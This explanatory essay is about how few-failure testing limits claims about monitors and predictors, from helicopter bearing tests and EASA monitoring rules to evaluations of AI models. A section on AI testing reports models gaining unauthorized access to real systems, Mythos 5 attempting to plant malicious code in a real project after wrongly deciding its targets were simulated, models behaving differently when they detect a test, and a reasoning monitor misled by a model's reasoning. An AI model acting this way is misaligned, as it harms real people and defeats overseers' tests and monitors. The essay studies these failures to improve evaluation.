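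Dempsey and Brandon's remedy is to start from faults that occurred naturally in the fleet. They used records of pitted gears from Apache helicopters to design rig tests with gears of comparable material, heat treatment and tooth loads. They planned to overload these gears until they pitted, instead of cutting a defect into them. They calculated that nine tests would be enough to establish that the indicator differs between damaged and undamaged gears. That is weaker than establishing a high detection rate, since even nine detections out of nine would show, with 95% confidence, only that the indicator detects at least 72% of such damage.

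A teardown, the dismantling and inspection of a removed part, reveals the actual damage but not how long the part would have lasted. Mechanics also have more reason to dismantle parts that set off an alarm, but they can find missed detections only by dismantling parts that didn't. *Bearing Envelope Analysis Window Selection* (Bechhoefer and Menon, 2009) describes a helicopter's oil cooler fan in which a teardown found extensive bearing damage that the monitor had missed.

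Simulation can supply any number of failures, but simulated machines fail only in the ways the simulator's designers included, so a predictor can learn the simulator's equations and still be wrong about real wear.

Engineers can also run a new monitor silently, recording its predictions without acting on them while existing maintenance continues. Bristow's trials of the anomaly detector on its Super Pumas compared two monitors in this way. The method is safe because it removes no protection, and it tests the monitor on real aircraft. But the existing maintenance still replaces parts before they fail, so most records remain censored. Without teardowns, which Bristow's trials lacked, engineers can't tell which monitor was right when the two disagree.

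### The US Army's bearing tests

On one US Army helicopter model, two hanger bearings support the shaft that drives the tail rotor. If either fails, the tail rotor stops turning and the pilot loses directional control. *Summary of U.S. Army Seeded Fault Tests for Helicopter Bearings* (Prinzinger and Rickmeyer, 2016) describes tests on 11 of these bearings, 10 of them with planted faults. Engineers later took the bearings apart and rated their condition from green (fully functional) to red (replace immediately).

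| Planted fault | Bearings | Condition afterward | Readings above the red alert limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut grease seal | 3 | Green | None |
| Too little or heat-damaged grease | 2 | Green | 3, all on one bearing |
| Poor grease and saltwater | 1 | Green | None |
| Fine sand | 1 | Green | None |
| Pit machined into the outer ring | 1 | Green | None |
| Saltwater corrosion | 2 | Red | 780 and 547 |
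| None (taken from an aircraft) | 1 | Green | None |

Eight of the ten planted faults left the bearing working properly, even after 300 to 1,500 hours on the rig. Engineers stopped most of these tests because the vibration readings weren't rising. The teardown report on the bearing with the machined pit didn't record any damage to the ring. These eight tests are useful evidence about false alarms and how well the bearings tolerate abuse, but they don't show whether the monitor would detect a failing bearing.

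Both corroded bearings set off repeated alarms. Two detections out of two show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor detects at least 22% of such faults. They provide little evidence about how well it detects other kinds of damage, such as a cracked ring.

The engineers then combined the 11 bearings with 11 others, some from working aircraft. Three of the 22 were rated red and the other 19 green. The engineers calculated an alert limit of 31.91 for one vibration measure. All three red bearings exceeded it, but so did one green bearing, which had a higher reading than two of the red ones.

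The Army's standard is 90% detection with 90% confidence. Meeting it would normally require 22 faulty parts with no misses, or 38 with one. The engineers met it with only three by assuming that readings from faulty bearings follow a Weibull distribution, a family of curves common in failure statistics. They fitted the curve to the three readings and found the limit that at least 90% of faulty bearings should exceed. Most of the apparent certainty comes from the assumed curve, because without it, three detections out of three at a limit chosen in advance would show a detection rate of at least 46% at the same confidence.

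Tests on another bearing, in the mechanism that tilts the main rotor blades, showed that the same planted fault can develop very differently. Engineers left only a thin film of grease in two of these bearings. One ran for more than 700 hours and was still rated green. The other overheated after just over 200 hours, in an event that developed over about five hours.

Healthy parts are easier to obtain, but their health also needs independent confirmation. The Army was considering whether to count a part as healthy, without a teardown, after enough flight hours with normal vibration readings. This would save money, but a damaged part that the monitor missed would then count as a correct result. Opening a random sample of the parts with normal readings would be safer.

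### How benchmarks mislead

A public benchmark supplies the true failure times, so researchers can score a predictor immediately. In C-MAPSS, every simulated training engine runs to failure because no crew repairs or replaces it early. A high score on C-MAPSS is therefore no evidence that a predictor can learn from the censored records a real operator would have.

A ranking of methods on FD001, the easiest and most popular subset, may not hold for a fleet with varied routes and several ways to fail. Salinas-Camus and colleagues compared three models, and the particle filter had the lowest error on FD001 but the highest on engines that could also develop a fan fault.

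Splitting one engine's readings between training and test data can inflate a score even more. If researchers randomly assign 80% of all readings to training and the rest to testing, about 96% of the test readings will have a training reading from the same engine one cycle earlier or later. If neighboring readings resemble each other more than they resemble readings from other engines, a model can find the nearest match, copy its remaining useful life (RUL) and be wrong by only one cycle. It would appear almost perfect without having learned anything about wear, but it would have no such match for a new engine.

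### What success without failure can prove

Critical systems often pass every test, and engineers have to decide how much that proves. If each trial has an independent probability *p* of failure, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still gives this result a 5% chance is approximately

*p* = 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, an engineer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. The same reasoning applies to running time. If failures occur at a constant rate, *T* hours without one show that the rate is below about 3/*T* per hour.

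| Claim, with 95% confidence | Evidence needed if nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| At least 95% of faults detected | 59 faults detected in a row |
| At least 99% of faults detected | 299 faults detected in a row |
| Failure rate below 1 in 100,000 hours | About 300,000 hours |
| Failure rate below 1 in a billion hours | About 3 billion hours |

A fleet of 100 helicopters, each flying 500 hours a year, would need six years to accumulate 300,000 hours and 60,000 years to accumulate 3 billion. One failure raises the requirement from 300,000 hours to about 474,000.

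A detection rate takes even longer to establish in service, because only flights with faults provide data for it. If a fault is present on one flight in 10,000 and each flight is a separate case, collecting 59 faults will take about 590,000 flights. The operator also needs another way to find the faults that the monitor misses.

These figures assume that the system stays the same and that the tests resemble its use. A thousand new bearings that each run for 300 hours provide 300,000 hours of experience, but none of it shows how a bearing behaves at 3,000 hours. A software update can introduce a new fault, so hours logged with the old version may not count toward the new one.

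Even a long clean record supports only modest predictions. Suppose an engineer begins by considering every failure rate equally plausible. After *T* hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another *s* hours is

*T* / (*T* + *s*)

After 300,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours is 99.7%, but the chance of another 300,000 is only 50%. An engineer who wants to claim more than this needs other evidence, such as known physics or tests of the separate parts.

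Engineers can also learn more from each test by recording a measurement instead of a pass or fail. Roach and Rice did this in *Convergence of Multiple Statistical Methods for Calculating the Probability of Detection* (2017) with a sensor that detects cracks in a helicopter's frame. The sensor is a soft patch with fine channels, some under vacuum and some open to the air. When a crack connects them, the vacuum leaks and the sensor gives an alarm. Roach and Rice recorded the length of each crack when the alarm went off, and the lengths ranged from 0.125 to 0.320 inches.

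They assumed that the logarithms of these lengths follow a bell curve. They calculated with 95% confidence that the sensor detects 90% of cracks by the time the cracks reach 0.31 inches, short of the 0.75-inch limit they had set as a goal. This took fewer tests than the 51 or more that conventional methods require. The approach suits a crack that grows along a known path toward a fixed sensor. For false alarms, they had only a count, which was zero in more than 200 fatigue tests, so by the 3/*n* rule the rate is below about 1.5% per test.

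### Planted problems for AI models

AI developers run a version of seeded-fault tests by giving a model an opportunity to misbehave. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, tested models from six companies in simulated scenarios to look for harmful behavior by agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, tested four models and confirmed no cases of sabotage (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

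The 3/*n* rule applies to such a result if the scenarios are independent and resemble real use. A thousand scenarios without sabotage would then show that the rate is below 0.3%, but a service that handles ten million sessions could still have up to 30,000 cases.

Planted problems also cover only the faults that developers think to plant. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its pre-release audits had not warned of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

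Anthropic then used the incidents as naturally occurring faults to test its monitors. One set of classifiers would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. As with the Army's three faulty bearings, the sample is too small to establish a high detection rate. Three out of three shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is at least 37%. Another monitor, which read the models' written reasoning, would have missed the most serious incident because that reasoning led it to treat the target as simulated.

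### Extrapolating to rare behavior

A developer who can test 1,000 requests but expects a million has to estimate failures too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts by replacing the pass or fail for each request with an elicitation probability, the chance that a single attempt at the request produces a harmful answer. A language model may give a different answer each time, so a request that it refuses once may still produce a harmful answer in one attempt out of 10,000.

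They then study how the highest of these probabilities grow as the number of requests increases. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, they assume that

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

and estimate *C* and *k* from the ten riskiest requests in the test. Suppose *Q* is one in a million for *n* = 100 and one in 10,000 for *n* = 1,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third again for every tenfold increase, it will be about 2.7 for *n* = 10,000 and 1.8 for *n* = 100,000. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although no request in the test did so more than rarely.

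Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the sampled requests instead of the riskiest ten, produced forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

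The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same distribution as the real ones, so it can't account for a user who invents a new kind of attack.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) separates this kind of forecast from estimating how likely one particular rare event is. It also notes that finding a failure is not the same as estimating its probability. Searchers may find an example quickly because they looked in the right place, even if ordinary use would almost never produce it.

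*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) tests a method for estimating such a probability by concentrating samples near the event. In one example, direct sampling gave a probability of about 9 in 100,000. Ten versions of the method gave average estimates between 5 and 12 in 100,000, though individual runs often varied more widely. Researchers can check the method this way only when the event is common enough to count directly. For a one-in-a-billion event, they would have to trust that the method still works.

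*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) took 309 harmful requests, each in 25 wordings, and used 30% of the set to forecast the worst risks in the other 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but if the researchers assigned individual wordings at random, as their description suggests, nearly every request in the 70% also had a wording in the 30%. This overlap would resemble the benchmark in which one engine's readings appear in both training and testing. Keeping all the wordings of a request in the same group would better test forecasts for unfamiliar requests.

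### When a model recognizes the test

Unlike a bearing, a language model may infer from its instructions or surroundings that it is being tested, and act differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 90% of tests. It will misbehave in 1% of tests, so there is a 37% chance that 100 tests will show no misbehavior. If that happens, developers who apply the 3/*n* rule would put the rate below 3%, an error that more tests of the same kind would not correct.

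Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 during which Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The attempt caused no real-world harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied the model in simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

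Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's output describes the situation as simulated. This advice is sound because the original incident involved real people and the model attacked anyway. Good behavior deserves less weight when a model has detected the test, because developers can't tell whether it would behave the same way elsewhere.

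Such results are hard to interpret. In a simulation of one of its own incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might therefore behave better in a real situation, or they might mistake it for a simulation. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result outside the simulation.

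More realistic tests can narrow the possibilities. Developers can also restart an agent from the same point many times and change one detail, which is impossible with a gearbox. Anthropic did this with another model, which had stopped attacking a real system once it realized the system was real. The model continued the attack in most of the repeated runs, so its stopping may have been luck. Repeated runs can therefore show what might have happened if an operator had not stepped in, which partly avoids the paradox. However, they are still simulations, and the model may notice this.

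Field data avoid this problem because the situations are real, but developers have to find the failures. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, mostly from training and internal tests. An initial scan for signs of internet access selected 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four gives 95% confidence that the search detects at least 47% of such incidents. Anthropic could measure the detection rate more precisely by planting more known cases among the records and counting how many the search finds.

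## How much may safety depend on a prediction?

Tests seldom include enough failures to establish a high detection rate. Regulators therefore limit how much safety may depend on a monitor, and they ask for more evidence as that dependence grows.

Helicopters depend on monitoring more than most aircraft do. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2022-03* (2022) explains that a helicopter's rotors and drive system can contain more than a hundred critical parts, and that the failure of any one can be catastrophic. The agency judged that vibration health monitoring (VHM) had improved enough to play a larger role in preventing such failures, so it rewrote its guidance.

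EASA's *CS-29 Amendment 12* (2024) contains the result, AMC1 29.1465. An AMC, or "acceptable means of compliance," is one way to satisfy the underlying rule, and a manufacturer may propose another.

### Three levels of reliance

| Purpose of the monitor | What depends on it | Evidence before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Supplementary information | Nothing, because all existing maintenance continues | Safe installation and proper basic function |
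| Support for an operating rule | An added layer of protection, for example on offshore flights | Indirect evidence |
| Credit | The helicopter's fitness to fly, for example when the monitor replaces an inspection | Direct evidence |

Direct evidence comes from helicopters in service, tests with natural or planted faults, and trials on the aircraft. Indirect evidence includes the technology's record in other uses and models of how damage produces vibration.

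Approval applies to a specific purpose, not a whole system, so the same equipment could have credit for monitoring one bearing but provide only supplementary information about another.

The manufacturer of a supplementary monitor must state that installing it brings no safety benefit. GPMS, which makes such monitors, called this statement false in EASA's *Comment-Response Document (CRD) 2022-03* (2024), because an early warning can prevent an accident. The objection is reasonable, but the statement also discourages operators from relying on an unvalidated monitor to skip inspections.

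EASA requires a learned anomaly detector to pass the same demonstration as a traditional alert threshold. Otherwise the detector counts as supplementary, and staff may not use it for credit, even to help decide what to do about an alert from an approved indicator. A learned filter that removes false alarms, such as the one Leoni and colleagues built, would therefore need its own evidence. This rule is sensible because a filter that wrongly dismisses an alarm does as much harm as a monitor that never raises it.

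### An application for credit

The applicant first names the part, the failure, the damage that precedes it and the credit sought, such as extending an inspection interval from 10 to 100 flight hours. The applicant then determines what would happen if the damage went undetected.

If the result would be catastrophic, EASA starts from a target of at most one breakdown in a billion flight hours that could keep the monitoring system from detecting damage in time. Developers must also follow level A, the most rigorous level of design assurance. The target covers problems such as a sensor that has stopped working unnoticed, but not a working monitor that fails to recognize damage, which is a separate part of the application.

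The applicant can qualify for a less strict target in two ways. One is to use a mitigating action, which is an inspection or other monitoring that is fully independent of the VHM system. The action must provide at least one opportunity to find the damage in time. If it provides two or more, the target is relaxed further.

The other is to show that the preceding damage is rare. The limit is one case per 100,000 flight hours for damage that can lead to a catastrophic failure, one per 10,000 for a hazardous failure and one per 1,000 for a major one. Records from the same part justify more relief than records from similar designs.

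Those records can become misleading once the credit takes effect. If operators have been replacing a part every 1,000 hours, damage may be rare only because few parts get old. EASA therefore requires applicants to check whether a longer replacement interval would raise the damage rate.

One of the agency's examples shows how the relief works. The failure is catastrophic, there is no mitigating action, and data from similar designs show that the preceding damage occurs no more than once in 10,000 hours, which is ten times the limit. If the damage had met the limit, the monitor's target would have been one breakdown in 10 million hours. Because the damage is ten times too frequent, the applicant can propose a target ten times stricter, one in 100 million hours, and Level A still applies.

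If the applicant had direct records for the part, or added a mitigating action, the standard target would be one in 10 million, with design assurance at level B. EASA suggests that one in a million could then be acceptable, because the application has more support than the standard target requires.

The original proposal limited damage before catastrophic failures much more strictly, to one case in 10 million hours. The manufacturer Leonardo objected that if the monitor also broke down once in 10 million hours, multiplying the two rates would give one in 100 trillion, far stricter than the usual one-in-a-billion standard. Leonardo proposed the present limit of one in 100,000, which gives a combined rate of one in a trillion, and EASA accepted it.

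This multiplication leaves out how long a broken monitor goes unnoticed. Suppose the monitor breaks down once in 10 million hours, but each breakdown lasts 1,000 hours before anyone finds it. The monitor is then not working 0.01% of the time. If damage occurs once in 100,000 hours, unmonitored damage occurs once in a billion hours, rather than the once in a trillion that the multiplication gives. Regular checks of the sensors shorten the time a breakdown goes unnoticed, so they can matter as much as the sensors' reliability.

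### The prognostic interval

The prognostic interval is the shortest safe operating time from when damage becomes clearly detectable to when the helicopter is no longer fit to fly. EASA requires it to be at least three times the maximum interval between data reviews, so that staff have three chances to find the damage.

The failing bearing on G-WNSR gave about four flying hours of warning. Under this rule, staff would have had to review its data at least every 80 minutes, but the operator's limit was five hours. Later algorithms extended the warning to 16 hours, which would allow a little over five hours between reviews if no other bearing of that type failed faster. The agency describes a 15-hour review interval as best practice, but that would require damage to be detectable 45 hours before failure.

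GAMA, a manufacturers' association, suggested that the factor of three already allows for differences in how fast damage grows. EASA disagreed, so applicants have to measure the effect of known influences, such as load and assembly, and then apply the factor of three to the result.

### What four to seven tests can show

Once damage is clearly detectable, an alert has to be very likely at every review. EASA gives an example of demonstrating this with a worst-case distribution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the alert threshold is 10 and that readings from damaged parts average 16 with a standard deviation of 1.5. A miss seems almost impossible with these figures, because the threshold is four standard deviations below the average. In the worst case, the least favorable combination of helicopter, assembly and flight condition might lower the average to 14, and engineers might raise the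 standard deviation to 2 because they have few tests. The threshold is then only two standard deviations below the average, and the chance of an alert is about 98%.

Applicants can use a standard table to plan how many direct data points they need. Each point is normally one test on a separate part.

| Class of application | Points for a catastrophic failure | For a hazardous failure | For a major failure |
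|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Class 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Class 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Class 1 is for complex applications that meet only the minimum performance targets. An application moves to a higher-numbered class if it is simple, if it has larger safety margins (including a prognostic interval of six review intervals), or if a mitigating action could catch the damage by itself. The numbers apply separately to how damage grows and how well the monitor detects it.

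A learned detector would probably count as complex, because EASA expects a simple application to use standard processing with a track record in industry. The table also assumes that some experience with the method exists, so a novel detector might need more than seven tests.

Even seven tests are very few. The 2022 proposal had also required a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence, which GAMA called unrealistic with five to seven tests. The arithmetic supports GAMA, because without further assumptions that claim requires 29 detections in a row. Seven out of seven show only that the rate is at least 65%, at the same confidence. EASA replaced the figure with a qualitative assessment. When GAMA also asked for fewer tests, EASA refused, saying the number was "already very low."

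The tests can support a stronger claim than 65% because engineers record how far each reading exceeds the threshold, as Roach and Rice did with their crack sensor. The additional confidence depends on the assumed distribution, the chosen worst case and the safety factors.

The application therefore has a very precise target for equipment but a much vaguer one for detection. Suppose dangerous damage occurs once in 100,000 hours and a working monitor misses 1% of it. Missed damage then occurs once in 10 million hours, a hundred times as often as the standard for catastrophic failures allows, which is once in a billion hours. Some of the damaged parts would be replaced before they failed, and an inspection might find others. Even so, an independent inspection could improve safety a great deal in this example, and more reliable electronics would add little.

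### Controlled service introduction

Some assumptions can't be checked before approval, such as whether test-rig vibration resembles vibration in flight. Manufacturers check such assumptions during a controlled service introduction, a planned period of data collection after approval. EASA recommends at least eight helicopters, two operators, two years and 5,000 flight hours.

The suggested targets include fewer than one false alarm per 1,000 flight hours across the fleet and more than one in five alerts where maintenance is needed. The monitoring program should also identify all relevant damage.

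A 5,000-hour trial can test the false-alarm target. If it produces no more than one false alarm, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per 1,000 hours. The trial can hardly test detection, because if damage occurs once in 100,000 hours, there is only about a 5% chance that the trial will include a case.

Credit normally starts before this period ends, so the evidence at approval has to be sufficient by itself. If it isn't, the agency can grant partial credit with larger safety margins and decide on the rest later. GAMA argued that the usual standards require manufacturers to validate their assumptions before approval. EASA replied that limited testing can't validate all of them.

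### Why credit remains rare

Airlines and helicopter operators have a strong financial reason to want credit. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) reports that maintenance accounts for up to 20% of an operator's direct operating costs, and that most scheduled inspections find nothing to repair. Yet most health monitoring in aviation still covers non-critical systems or helps operators avoid unplanned downtime.

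Meissner and colleagues attribute this partly to missing rules. Large airplanes have no equivalent of the helicopter guidance, and some industry documents require a monitor to be effective without giving a way to measure this. A few manufacturers have obtained approvals for structural monitoring, including on parts of the Boeing 737, but the technical details are not public, so others can't copy the method.

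Validation is the other obstacle. An applicant who wants to double an inspection interval needs evidence about the longer interval before it has passed, and can't introduce dangerous faults into aircraft carrying passengers to get it. Failure data are scarce, so the uncertainty is hard to estimate. Operators must also be able to decline the monitor, so manufacturers have to keep the conventional inspections available.

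Meissner and colleagues also describe the helicopter guidance as excluding potentially catastrophic failures. That is no longer true in Europe, where the 2024 text includes such failures in its tables and examples. It is too early to know whether the change will lead to many approvals.

Manufacturers were doubtful. Airbus Helicopters warned that the proposed reliability targets could require two or three copies of a monitoring system, and that manufacturers would abandon such systems because of the cost and weight. GPMS said that earlier work on maintenance credit at Sikorsky had cost millions and barely extended the time between overhauls. GAMA's members could not agree on the safety targets, partly because the industry has no standard way to calculate the probability of structural failure.

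EASA reopened discussions with its working group and relaxed some requirements, but kept the basic approach. It also noted that supplementary monitors remain acceptable without this evidence. That answers much of the complaint about cost, because an operator can still benefit from an unproven monitor while continuing the inspections. GPMS's concern is more persuasive for monitors that support an operating rule. These monitors now need more work before and after approval, and a small operator may gain little from the extra work.

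### When is a second check independent?

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of damage and an inspection also misses 10%. If the misses are independent, the two together will miss only 1%. But if half of the monitor's misses are cracks beneath the surface that an inspector can't see either, the two together will miss at least 5%.

Monitoring methods that use different physical signals don't necessarily fail independently. On LN-OJF, the Super Puma helicopter that crashed in Norway, vibration monitoring and the search for metal debris missed the same crack.

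Software has the same problem. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of a program from one specification. In a million tests, six versions never failed and the worst failed less than 1% of the time. Two or more versions failed together in 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes in the same places.

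Language models may have even more in common, because developers train them on overlapping data and with similar methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-choice question, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

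The effect on cross-checking can be large. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with 90% accuracy, and software accepts an answer only when they agree.

| | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, random wrong choices | 10 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Overlapping errors, 60% agreement | 50 | 30 | 3.4% |

The overlap of 50 is invented, but it shows how a second model can protect much less than you would expect from its accuracy. Cross-checking still helps in this example, because one model alone would be wrong 10% of the time.

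A model that grades another's work can also favor answers like its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues, 2025) reports this bias and finds that models' mistakes tend to become more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend continues, checks of one model by another will become less independent as people begin to rely on them more.

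Two models can also share an error because one reads what the other wrote. Anthropic's reasoning monitor shared an error in this way when it accepted that a real target was simulated. A human reviewer who starts from the model's summary can be misled in the same way.

A checker is more likely to be independent if it uses different information. Running a program's tests, for example, provides evidence that doesn't depend on another model's opinion of the code. Developers can also measure independence by planting errors and counting how many get past both the model and its checker. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% do, they would need to plant 299 varied errors and have none get past both. Multiplying the model's miss rate by the checker's is not a substitute for this test.

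### Rules for learned models

Meissner and colleagues describe how the European aviation regulator classifies AI by how much authority a person keeps. At level 1A, software helps gather and analyze information, and the user makes every decision. At level 3B, the software acts without supervision and nobody can override it. Developers must define the conditions in which the system will operate and show that the data cover them. The requirements for data quality depend on how serious a failure would be. In November 2025 the regulator proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, designed to match the requirements of the EU AI Act.

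The AI Act assigns duties mainly by intended use. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and many medical devices. For these, developers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. They must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. This oversight must suit the risk and the system's autonomy. The Act sets no general detection rate or number of tests. For most of the uses it lists, developers assess their own compliance.

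The Act does require a second check in one case. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must normally verify it separately. Two people who look at the same blurred image may still make the same mistake.

Most of the Act's duties for high-risk AI were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses, and August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act mostly does not apply directly to civil aviation. Instead, the aviation regulator is supposed to build the Act's requirements into its own rules.

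The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also ties evidence to risk, reviewing high-risk medical devices more strictly than low-risk ones. The helicopter guidance ties evidence to reliance most explicitly. A monitor used only as an extra source of information needs no proof of detection, while the same monitor needs the most evidence when preventing a catastrophic failure depends on it and no independent check exists. A hospital could likewise require less evidence for a language model that drafts notes for a doctor to check against the patient's record than for one that sets doses a pump delivers automatically.

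### Can an updated model keep its approval?

A model can keep its approval through updates if the regulator approves in advance how it will be updated. The FDA calls the plan for these updates a predetermined change control plan, and it published final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes, how it will make and test each one, and their effect on benefits and risks. Changes that follow the plan don't need a new submission, but the device must keep its intended use.

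For example, a company that makes software for finding lung nodules might plan to retrain it whenever the company obtains scans from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the data, the tests and the lowest acceptable detection rate. It would not cover using the software to diagnose heart disease.

The AI Act has a similar provision. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning after release, changes that the developer specified in the original assessment don't count as substantial. For helicopter monitors, EASA describes regular performance reviews and a controlled process for changing alert criteria, but it doesn't describe any general permission for a model to retrain itself.

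These plans work better for narrow updates than for replacing a general-purpose language model. A hospital using a model through an online service can't specify changes that the supplier hasn't announced. It can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available, and it can test each new version before switching. A two-year service introduction would be impractical if the supplier withdrew versions after a few months.

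Repeated testing also raises the chance that a bad update will pass. Suppose an update that makes a model worse has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a developer submits 20 such updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Developers can reduce this risk with larger tests and fresh cases, but fresh cases of rare failures are hard to find.

Engineers can test a new vibration algorithm on recordings of old faults, because the algorithm doesn't affect what the sensor recorded. This works less well for an AI agent, because a new version may take a different action at the first step, and the old recording can't show what would have happened next. Developers have to rerun the whole task in a simulation, or restrict the new version to reversible actions until it has its own track record.

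## Can the confidence of language models and AI agents be calibrated in the same way?

Developers who rerun a set of tasks with each new version of a model can check its calibration at the same time. They need a confidence score for each answer and a record of which answers were right. The calculation is then the same as for bearings. But the score can come from several sources, and it isn't always a probability that the answer is correct.

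### What the number is a probability of

| Source of the number | Event it describes |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model produces this exact wording |
| Agreement among repeated answers | The model gives an answer with this meaning if asked again |
| A stated percentage | The answer is correct, taken at face value |
| A probe on internal activations | The answer is correct, for questions like those used to train the probe |

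A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "B" is the model's chance of choosing B. Confidence is harder to measure on open questions. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning, so each gets only part of that answer's probability.

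Developers can get around this by asking the same question many times and grouping the answers by meaning. If seven answers out of ten mean Paris, two Rome and one Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 70%. Semantic entropy summarizes the same groups in one number:

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Here *p* is the share of answers in each group. *H* is 0.80 in this example, 0 if all the answers agree, and 1.10 if they split evenly three ways. It can rank questions by how much their answers vary, but it isn't a probability, so developers need data on which answers were correct to convert it into a chance of error. Neither measure can reveal a mistake that the model repeats every time.

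A stated percentage is a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that the number's position in the response determines what information it can draw on. If the model writes it before any reasoning, the number can depend only on the question, so it is a forecast of whether the eventual answer will be right. If the model writes it after answering, it can also depend on the reasoning and the answer.

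A probe is a classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Developers train it on questions with known answers. It is the closest of the four to a learned failure predictor, because its probabilities come from recorded outcomes.

### Calibration before and after post-training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They also asked models to propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions partly generalized to new tasks but were less well calibrated there.

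A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. It was less well calibrated after post-training, which uses human feedback and reinforcement learning to make a model more useful. Post-training changed the model's probabilities much more than the number of questions it got right. Its average score on multiple-choice exams rose only from 73.7% to 74.0%.

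Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. Pretraining penalizes a model by −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that followed. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability to one of two answers in cases where that answer is right 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce its average penalty from 0.696 to 0.673. Training should remove errors this simple, provided the model can predict which answer it is about to give. Reinforcement learning typically rewards good answers instead of accurate probabilities, so it may not remove them.

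They tested this in more than 650 experiments on mathematics and trivia questions, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and 50 answers to each question. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration in mathematics, presumably because a model can't predict an answer it hasn't worked out yet. On school problems, the pretrained models became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the 50.

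People mostly use post-trained models, so agreement among a model's answers needs checking before anyone treats it as a probability. The percentage a model states as its confidence may be a better estimate. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites work in which the percentages that post-trained models stated were more reliable than their token probabilities.

Recent results for stated percentages vary widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-choice questions, asking each question three times. Some questions required mental simulation or exact arithmetic, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the color of a certain Madrid kiosk on a certain day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, while Gemini 3.1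 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

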